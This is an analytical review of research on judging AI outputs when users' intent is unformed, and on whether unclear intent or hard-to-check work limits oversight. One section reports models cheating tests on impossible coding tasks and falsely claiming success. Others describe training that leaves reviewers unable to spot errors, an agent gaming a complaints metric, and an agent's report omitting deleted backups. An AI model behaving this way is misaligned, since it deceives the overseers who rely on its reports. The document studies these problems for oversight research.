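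## Judging work for someone who has not yet decided what they want

A manager may have a goal without being able to state it fully. But sometimes the person asking for the work hasn't yet decided what they want, so asking them questions can't reveal it.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks a model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is neutral and formal. It feels wrong to the user, who can't say why and asks for a "unique tone". The model asks what kind, but the user doesn't know. The next draft is too emotional, and the revision is too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that they want an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

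If the writer had known this all along, the intent would have been hidden, and a good clarifying question could have saved several drafts. But when the model wrote the first draft, nobody could have said which tone was right, so a judge can't fairly blame that draft for missing it. The judge could still have checked that the draft was a personal essay about a hard lesson, because the writer already wanted that.

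### Preferences that form when somebody asks

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering a question about them, rather than recalling preferences they already have.

In one experiment, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
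- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

People setting a price seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little, while people making a choice focus more on the odds. Neither answer can be singled out as the true preference. Several economists tried to eliminate these reversals with larger stakes and clearer instructions, and mostly failed. But the reversals disappeared in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback, and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency.

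People's preferences can depend on how they are asked for them. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. Slovic explains that the most important feature counts for more in a choice than in a matching task of this kind. Asking people to choose between two AI drafts could therefore produce a different winner from asking them to score each draft, even if nobody makes a mistake.

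Slovic limits this account to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. A manager who commissions the same complaints summary every quarter probably knows what they want from it. An evaluator can roughly check whether a preference has settled by asking about it in two ways, for example by having the writer choose between two tones and later score each one. If the answers conflict, and still conflict when the evaluator repeats the questions, the preference probably hasn't settled.

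### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed something similar in people grading the output of language models. They asked nine practitioners who had built products with them to think aloud for up to 40 minutes while using a tool called EvalGen, which suggests criteria, collects "good" or "bad" grades, and looks for automatic checks that agree with the grades. For the task, a model had picked out and described up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

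Grading the outputs changed the criteria the practitioners were using to grade them, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for instance, had required every entity to be a proper noun, and later decided it was enough if most were. One practitioner marked outputs as bad without believing they were, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

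The researchers conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria for judging outputs before seeing any, and they doubt that more time would settle them. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people. Most of them worked on a task the researchers had picked, and all nine had GPT-4 suggest criteria, so some may only have discovered that they disagreed with a rule they hadn't written.

Even if the drift is real, it may not be an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) studied ten experts (dietitians and maths teachers) and ten lay people who had used such services. For each of three prompts, participants wrote criteria for a good reply, looked at three models' replies, and then added to or revised their criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

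Some of the later criteria corrected errors. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after a reply recommended both. Other later criteria seemed to come from how the replies happened to look. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting before seeing the replies and an average of 1.4 afterwards, and one of them now wanted a bulleted list of foods. The criteria of experts, lay people and models also became more alike after all three groups were given the same replies.

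Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is drift and how much is overfitting, which here means tailoring a standard so closely to a few examples that it fits other work badly. Their study can't settle the question, because everyone saw the same three replies to each prompt. The dietitian's new rule may not be drift, since a dietitian would presumably have objected to those diets if asked. The reply probably just reminded them of a standard they already held. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is a real change, but it also lowered the standard to what the model could manage.

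An experiment could separate these explanations by showing different people different replies. If the people who saw bulleted lists want lists and the others don't, the examples are setting the standard. Testing the new criteria on new replies would also help. If they predict better than the old criteria which replies a person will find useful, the person has learned something about what they want.

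### Training a model to help people find out

Kim and colleagues built DiscoverLLM to train models for conversations like the one about the essay. Their simulated user has intents arranged in trees, from broad to specific. In one tree, "includes an animal" leads to "includes a pet", which leads to "includes a cat". The user starts out aware of only a few broad intents and can't ask for anything more specific until the model brings it up.

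If a user's specific intent is a poem about a cat, the user discovers it at once when the model writes one or asks directly whether the pet should be a cat. Related alternatives, such as a dog or a hamster, also help, each adding 0.25 to a running score. When the score passes a threshold set at random between 0 and 1, the intent moves one step, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. With a threshold of 0.4, a dog and a hamster together would move an undiscovered intent to emerging, and the user could then hint at the right kind of animal but not name it.

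The model earns one point for each intent the user discovers, minus a penalty for long replies:

reward = newly discovered intents − min(0.001 × tokens over the limit, 1)

The limit in the main training runs was 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A 750-token reply that revealed two intents would score 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and tested them in five-turn conversations. The table compares the most fully trained version of each with the best of its untrained or differently trained versions. "Discovered" leaves out intents that every model found or that none did. "Satisfied" is the share of the most specific intents that the final work met. It also leaves out some intents that didn't distinguish the models.

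| Model and task | Discovered, best alternative | Discovered, DiscoverLLM | Satisfied, best alternative | Satisfied, DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, creative writing | 38.2% | 42.4% | 30.0% | 28.4% |
| Llama, technical writing | 49.1% | 49.0% | 36.0% | 35.9% |
| Llama, drawing | 45.6% | 51.6% | 32.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen, creative writing | 39.0% | 45.2% | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen, technical writing | 41.3% | 48.2% | 33.8% | 35.5% |
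| Qwen, drawing | 47.0% | 48.7% | 35.6% | 38.6% |

The training usually helped, but in creative writing the trained Llama led the user to discover more intents and then produced work that satisfied slightly fewer of the user's intents. The untrained Qwen nearly always revised a single draft, even when the user was vaguely unhappy with it. The most successful version alternated between offering several options and developing one of them.

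When Kim and colleagues merely prompted Llama to help users discover their intents, it mostly asked questions that the simulated user couldn't answer, and its scores fell. This fits the essay example but is weak evidence about people, because the researchers built the simulated user so that it couldn't answer such questions.

A larger limitation is that every simulated user starts with a complete intent to be discovered. A language model wrote each set of trees by listing the features of a finished story, article or drawing and then making them more general. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model how people discover what they want, not how they construct it, and that real people may start with no direction. The person with the essay might have been just as happy with a funny one if the model had written that first.

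In a user study of DiscoverLLM, 75 people wrote a story, poem or essay with one of three models. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84% with DiscoverLLM, 80% with the untrained Qwen and 72% with the prompted one. With about 25 people per group, the lead over the untrained model is one person. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a real reversal of preference. This supports the assumption that people mostly refine what they want as they go, but reversals would also be rare if people simply adopted the model's first decent idea.

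### Recording and re-grading

An evaluator can allow for a person not yet knowing what they want and still judge the work by a standard set independently of it. The steps below combine what these studies suggest, though nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. **Record the criteria before the person sees any output.** The person marks each one as firm, tentative or undecided. Szymanski and colleagues recommend recording experts' criteria at this stage, so that they reflect professional standards and not the features of a particular reply.
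2. **Show varied drafts.** They should differ in ways that matter to the task and preferably come from more than one model. *RubricCraft* has the apt subtitle "Where Solutions Diverge, Criteria Emerge" (2026), and three similar drafts would reveal little.
3. **Record every change and the reason for it.** The record should say which draft prompted the change, and whether the person remembered something, learned something or changed their mind.
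4. **Re-grade the earlier work under the final criteria.** The person should do this without seeing the old grades.
5. **Report both scores.**

Kim and colleagues found that models' options were often too similar to help, but variety can also go too far. In technical writing, DiscoverLLM varied even the conventions that every article had to follow. Ordinary chat also makes options hard to compare. In interviews for *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026), seven of eight heavy users of language models had trouble trying an alternative without losing their context or cluttering the conversation. It is better to show drafts side by side and label their differences. *DimSteer* (2026) does something similar by giving writers controls for qualities such as warmth or directness, on the theory that people can recognise a preference they couldn't have named.

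People may also need an explanation before they can form a preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tested shopping assistants on simulated users whose preferences develop as they learn about the products. No assistant explained technical features without being asked, and none recovered more than 54% of what the user came to want.

For the essay, the two sets of scores might look like this (constructed, out of 10):

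| Draft | Original criteria | Final criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 3 |
| Highly emotional | 8 | 4 |
| Restrained but revealing | 7 | 9 |

The emotional draft best answers the request for a "unique tone", but the writer now wants the restrained one. An evaluator who used only the original scores would recommend the wrong essay. The final scores alone would make the emotional draft look like a mistake, even though it did what the writer had asked and helped them decide what they wanted.

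Some of the change may just be inconsistency. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, with AI-generated ideas mixed in. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, but individual ratings changed a lot. One person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. By that standard, none of the changes in the essay table would be convincing alone.

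The writer should also re-grade a few drafts under the original criteria. If those grades rise by a point, the writer has probably become more lenient, and the evaluator should subtract that point before attributing the rest of the increase to the new criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen made a similar correction after tuning an AI system to the researchers' first ratings. The system's later ideas had seemed better, but the gain disappeared once they adjusted for the change in how people rated the same idea when it was repeated.

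### Help or persuasion

The transcript may be identical whether a model helps a writer discover a taste for restraint or talks the writer into it. In both cases the writer sees a draft, likes it, and says it is what they wanted.

The casino experiment rules out the simplest test, comparing the final choice with what the person would have wanted without any influence. When someone has not yet formed a preference, there may be no uninfluenced preference to compare with, since even asking for a price rather than a decision affects the answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, accept this for surveys that ask people what they would pay for things like wetlands. They want survey designers to act as architects who help build a defensible value, not as archaeologists who uncover one. Slovic also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's worry about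 doctors who help patients decide on treatment. A doctor who is helping to construct a patient's preferences should do so consciously and without dominating, but MacLean offers no simple rules for this.

It can still help to randomly vary which drafts writers see first. If they end up wanting whatever came first, the order is influencing their choice. The evaluator can also ask for the reason behind a new criterion and check whether it refers to the writer's own purpose. "My brother will read this, and I don't want to embarrass him" would apply to any draft from any model, whereas "I like how this one sounds" might only describe the draft on the screen.

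Another check is to ask again later, without the draft in view. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and, within a week, returned to where they had started. In a second experiment, this took no more than 15 minutes. A writer who still wants restraint a week later has better evidence that the preference is their own. The check isn't decisive, because preferences that people form without persuasion can also fade, and a persuaded person may stay persuaded.

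The reward used to train the model also matters. The preferences of DiscoverLLM's simulated users are fixed before the conversation starts, so the model can't change them and earns reward only for finding them. If a developer used the same reward with real people and counted each new preference they expressed, the model would earn as much for creating a preference as for finding one. To avoid this, the developer could withhold the reward until the person had seen serious alternatives, preferably from another model, and still wanted the same thing some days later.

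## Whether unclear intent or hard checking will limit oversight

Even if models stopped making mistakes in complaints summaries, the manager would still have to decide whether the leaders need figures, cases or recommendations. Some researchers think oversight in general is heading this way. They expect work to become cheap and reliable, so that what limits oversight is people's decisions about what they want. Others think people usually know roughly what they want, such as a medical treatment that works or an AI system that is safe to release, but can't tell whether expert-level work delivers it.

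### The case that intent is the limit

Mathematics comes closest to the first picture. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collects 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If a proof passes, nobody has to follow it to know that it proves the statement. But the statement in Lean may not be the one mathematicians had in mind.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a related case in which the published problem was vaguely worded. AI first solved one version without anyone being sure that it was the one Paul Erdős had meant. In January 2026, after members of an online forum had settled on the version they took to be the real problem, GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to cover it. People were still needed to decide which problem to solve, though no longer to find the proof.

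Some software researchers expect the same in their field. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the main challenge for reliable AI-written code is turning what users want into specifications a computer can check, and that only the user can say whether a specification is right. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) expect specifications to become the bottleneck as agents get better at writing code and proofs.

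An older paper, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), sets out the theory behind this view. It describes a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both get the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it.

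In one example, the person makes two items, choosing between paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.54 and a staple at 0.46. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. But the robot would infer a strong preference from this and make 90 more paperclips, worth 48.6. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.08 on their own items but gains 1.4 on the robot's.

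These games have become much larger. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals. A simulated builder working with the assistant completed more of the house and needed about 158 building actions instead of 200. Real players also needed fewer actions. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, saw the player break one block, and removed the other extra blocks. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for learning near-optimal strategies over repeated interactions, but the human still starts with knowledge of the goal that the assistant lacks.

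Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that AI misalignment comes entirely from this difference in knowledge, because anyone who could write down the right reward could program it into the machine. Their claim leaves out the difficulty of checking the AI's work. A patient can't tell when a treatment plan is wrong as a Minecraft player can when a wall is too high.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives a broader account, in which contracts leave things out because nobody thought of them, because spelling them out costs too much, or because no court could verify compliance. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because law and custom supply the missing term. Custom helps less when nobody can verify whether a term was met. The manager could add "the cases must be typical" to the complaints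 request, but enforcing this would mean reading a good share of the 1,240 complaints.

### Why more data about people may not reveal their goals

If unclear intent limits oversight, it may be hard to fix by having models learn what people want from watching them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that working out what a person wants would be hard even for a system with unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He considers this problem wide open.

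Intent is hard to infer from behaviour because people make mistakes, and a record of behaviour doesn't show which choices were mistakes. Suppose a manager always approves summaries that open with good news. The manager may want to reassure the leaders, or may want an accurate picture and be too easily impressed by a cheerful first paragraph. Both explanations predict every approval equally well, so more approvals won't show which is right, but each explanation calls for a different summary.

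Greater predictive accuracy doesn't help either. A perfect model of the manager would reproduce the manager's approvals, including the mistaken ones. To do better than the manager, the system needs a theory of which choices were mistakes, and Christiano doubts that such a theory is any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

The argument also applies to clarifying questions, because answers are behaviour too. But it is weaker for everyday tasks. Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about mistakes work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would for designing a city or running a company. For a one-page summary, someone can show the manager what the cheerful paragraph left out and ask again. Someone has to notice the omission first, so in this case finding out the manager's intent depends on checking the work.

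### The case that checking is the limit

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue the other side. They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They don't think a lack of clear criteria is enough to make a task hard to supervise. They count writing as easy to supervise, because people can usually recognise good writing even if they can't define it.

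Their main example is judging whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing goals of its own. The intent is fairly clear, since the developer wants an accurate probability. But researchers can't safely release the system to find out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, and judge how much it shows. Physicists believed for decades in an invisible medium that carried light, and experiments eventually corrected them, but a developer who releases a dangerous system may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

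Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which reviewers would spot 80. Training it on the reviewers' approval removes 75 of those and none of the other 20. The work now has only 25 errors, but reviewers catch 20% of them instead of 80%.

Combining results is a further problem because studies can share an assumption. If ten studies each had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if they all depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Someone could check each study carefully and still be far too confident in the conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that current methods for splitting a hard judgement into easier ones don't handle such shared uncertainty well, and some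 of the smaller judgements may still be hard.

One reply is that models will check their own work, but their record so far is mixed. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models date from the first half of 2026, and the Institute's researchers accept that people can still catch many errors of this kind fairly easily. Unclear intent doesn't explain these failures, because a model can report that it couldn't do the task without knowing any more about what the user wants.

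In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also argue that checking is the limit, on economic grounds. The cost of automating work keeps falling, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They contrast their view with that of Agrawal and colleagues (2025), who treat human judgement as the main limit on what people gain from AI. They also expect verification to get scarcer, because automating junior jobs removes the practice that turns juniors into experts. For example, new employees who never compile a complaints summary may not learn to spot a bad one.

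Catalini and colleagues' model is theoretical, and much of its conclusion follows from assuming that verification stays limited by human time. Lean, which checks formal proofs automatically, is a clear exception. They also count work that scores well but violates "unmeasured intent" as a verification failure, so their argument can't really show that checking matters more than intent.

### How each problem affects the other

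A clear statement of intent often makes work easier to check. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that, like ClarifyGPT, uses disagreements between candidate programs to decide what to ask the user. For the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Answering no clarifies the request and rules out every program that keeps duplicates. In one study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84% of AI-written code with the tool, compared with 40% without it. Because each answer both clarifies intent and helps with checking, the study can't show which caused the gain.

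But the specification can be wrong in ways that people miss. One specification for the same task required every element in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", although a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. It should also have required the result to include every shared element. This specification was only two lines long, and one for a payroll system would give reviewers many more chances to miss an error.

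Models have trouble writing specifications too. Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 programming contest problems and asked for a formal specification of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a correct one for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. The models could often write correct code for problems they failed to specify correctly. A model judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that the researchers caught by running test cases.

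Contest problems are usually precise, so vague intent doesn't explain most of these failures. The same seems true in mathematics. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 statements that didn't match the intended mathematics. At least 83% of the faults arose in translating wording that was accurate and explicit. Oversight can therefore fail because someone translated the request badly, even if the person making it knows what they want and the proof checker is perfect.

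These faults don't always matter much. An audit of 100 statements found 14 unfaithful ones, but only three weakened the intended claim enough that a proof might be wrongly counted as a success. AI provers also help find such faults. If a prover refutes an easy special case known to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

The most worrying case combines a capable model with a gap between instructions and intent that the supervisor can't see. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from economics the result that rewarding the easily measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test scores, for example, encourages them to teach to the test. Similarly, an agent told to reduce the number of open complaints may close them without helping anyone. Its manager could catch this by calling some customers, but if the dashboard shows only open complaints, the result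 looks like success. It may be better to set no numerical target than one that covers only half of what the manager wants.

### What goes wrong in ordinary use

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website, sampled over two weeks in April and May 2026. A language model labelled each conversation and looked for friction, meaning anything that impeded the user's progress, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. It found friction in 49.7% of them. The table shows the main sources of friction.

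| Source of friction | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| User's request underspecified | 18.8% |
| Underspecified request that the model then misinterpreted | 42.0% |
| Model alone (mostly limited ability or invented facts) | 38.6% |

Underspecified requests therefore contributed to the friction in about 61% of the conversations that had any, or 30% of all conversations. The model alone was the source of friction in about 19% of all conversations. This is decent evidence that, in everyday chat, unclear intent causes more visible trouble than the model's failings do.

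It is much weaker evidence about which problem will limit oversight, because unclear intent is easier to notice than an error that is hard to check. People usually notice when a reply isn't what they wanted. But if someone receives a contract with a subtly invalid clause, thanks the model and leaves, the conversation looks smooth. The labelling model could flag the clause only if it recognised the error. A count of friction will therefore tend to miss the hard-to-check errors that worry the other side.

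The labels are also uncertain. For each type of label, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from another dataset. Accuracy was 56% at first, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the same ten conversations, which is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. They couldn't check the labels on the Claude.ai conversations because they received only grouped results.

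The study also provides little evidence about expert work, because it excludes Claude Code and Anthropic's other agent products, and nobody checked whether the finished work was right. In the highest-stakes conversations, users reworked the model's output less often than in the next tier down (52% of conversations compared with 60%) and asked for explanations more often (21% compared with 11%). Shao and colleagues worry that oversight weakens where it matters most. But asking for an explanation can also be a way of checking, and the grouped data can't show whether that checking worked.

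### A test for which limit matters more

An experiment could measure the effects of unclear intent and hard checking separately by removing one at a time. HealthBench found that missing context explains little of the disagreement between physicians, but this can't settle which one will limit oversight because it doesn't measure how often people accept bad work.

To remove the intent problem, the person who wants the work writes down exactly what would count as right, and the supervisor shows they have understood by sorting a few sample results into right and wrong. Any serious errors in the work the supervisor then accepts come from the difficulty of checking. To remove the checking problem, the supervisor gets only the original vague request but learns every relevant fact about the work, including every error. Any remaining failures come from unclear intent.

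*Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests taking the facts for tests of this kind from tasks like those in sandwiching experiments or from completed research whose results came out too late for the model to have learned them.

Let a be the chance that the work follows the intended reading, and b the chance that it contains no serious error that the supervisor missed. If the two are independent, the chance of success in ordinary conditions is:

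success = a × b

Fixing the intent sets a to 1, so the success rate in that condition measures b. Perfect checking sets b to 1 and measures a. With constructed numbers, the results might be:

| Task | Intent fixed, ordinary checking (b) | Perfect checking, vague intent (a) | Expected with neither (a × b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a complaints summary | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Judging whether a new AI system is safe | 50% | 90% | 45% |
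| Having an agent clear out old records | 80% | 75% | 60% |

If actual success with neither kind of help is lower than the figure in the last column, vague intent is probably also making the work harder to check. For the summary, a result of 50% instead of 57% would mean that b falls from 95% to about 83% when the supervisor doesn't know what the work is for. The calculation assumes that the model can always do the work once it is told the intent and its own errors, and some runs should provide both kinds of help to test this.

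It also assumes that the supervisor isn't the person who wants the work. A manager who wanted the summary themselves and had perfect information about it could keep rejecting drafts until one was right, so vague intent would lead to extra rounds instead of bad results. The experiment should count those rounds. If the manager hasn't yet decided what they want, nobody can fix the intent in advance, so the test doesn't apply.

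For writing, results like those in the first row would justify spending money on better questions, perhaps with menus like those of Zhou and colleagues, and on showing people varied drafts. More careful proofreading could add at most three points. For research like that in the second row, more questions would achieve little, and the money should go on independent replication, planted errors and tests with known answers. Much other research is less clear-cut. For example, a request to summarise recent work on mRNAs may be both vague and hard to check.

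For agents, whether unclear intent or hard checking limits oversight depends on the action. Before an agent deletes records, it must be clear which ones the manager means. Afterwards, someone needs to find out what was deleted, and the agent's own report may not mention that this included the backups. An accurate log helps with checking what was deleted but doesn't clarify which records the manager meant.

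Some existing results resemble the two conditions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with a complete written brief still left most of the hidden defects in place. Lean checks proofs almost perfectly, but some Lean proofs still establish the wrong statement. Comparing the two conditions requires measuring both on the same tasks, which no study seems to have done.

More capable models should raise both numbers on a fixed set of tasks. The models will make fewer mistakes, and with access to old reports and messages they should guess better what the manager meant. But b could rise more slowly than people expect, because the errors that remain after training will tend to be those that reviewers miss. If supervisors trust the model more and check less, b could even fall.

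People will also give better models longer tasks. A model that guesses each unstated choice correctly 95% of the time will get all ten choices in a short task right about 60% of the time. A better model that is right 99% of the time will get every choice right only about 37% of the time on a task with a hundred of them. The same arithmetic applies to errors that need checking. Researchers should therefore repeat the test on both the old tasks and the longer ones that people actually delegate, because results could improve steadily on the old tasks while getting worse on the longer ones.
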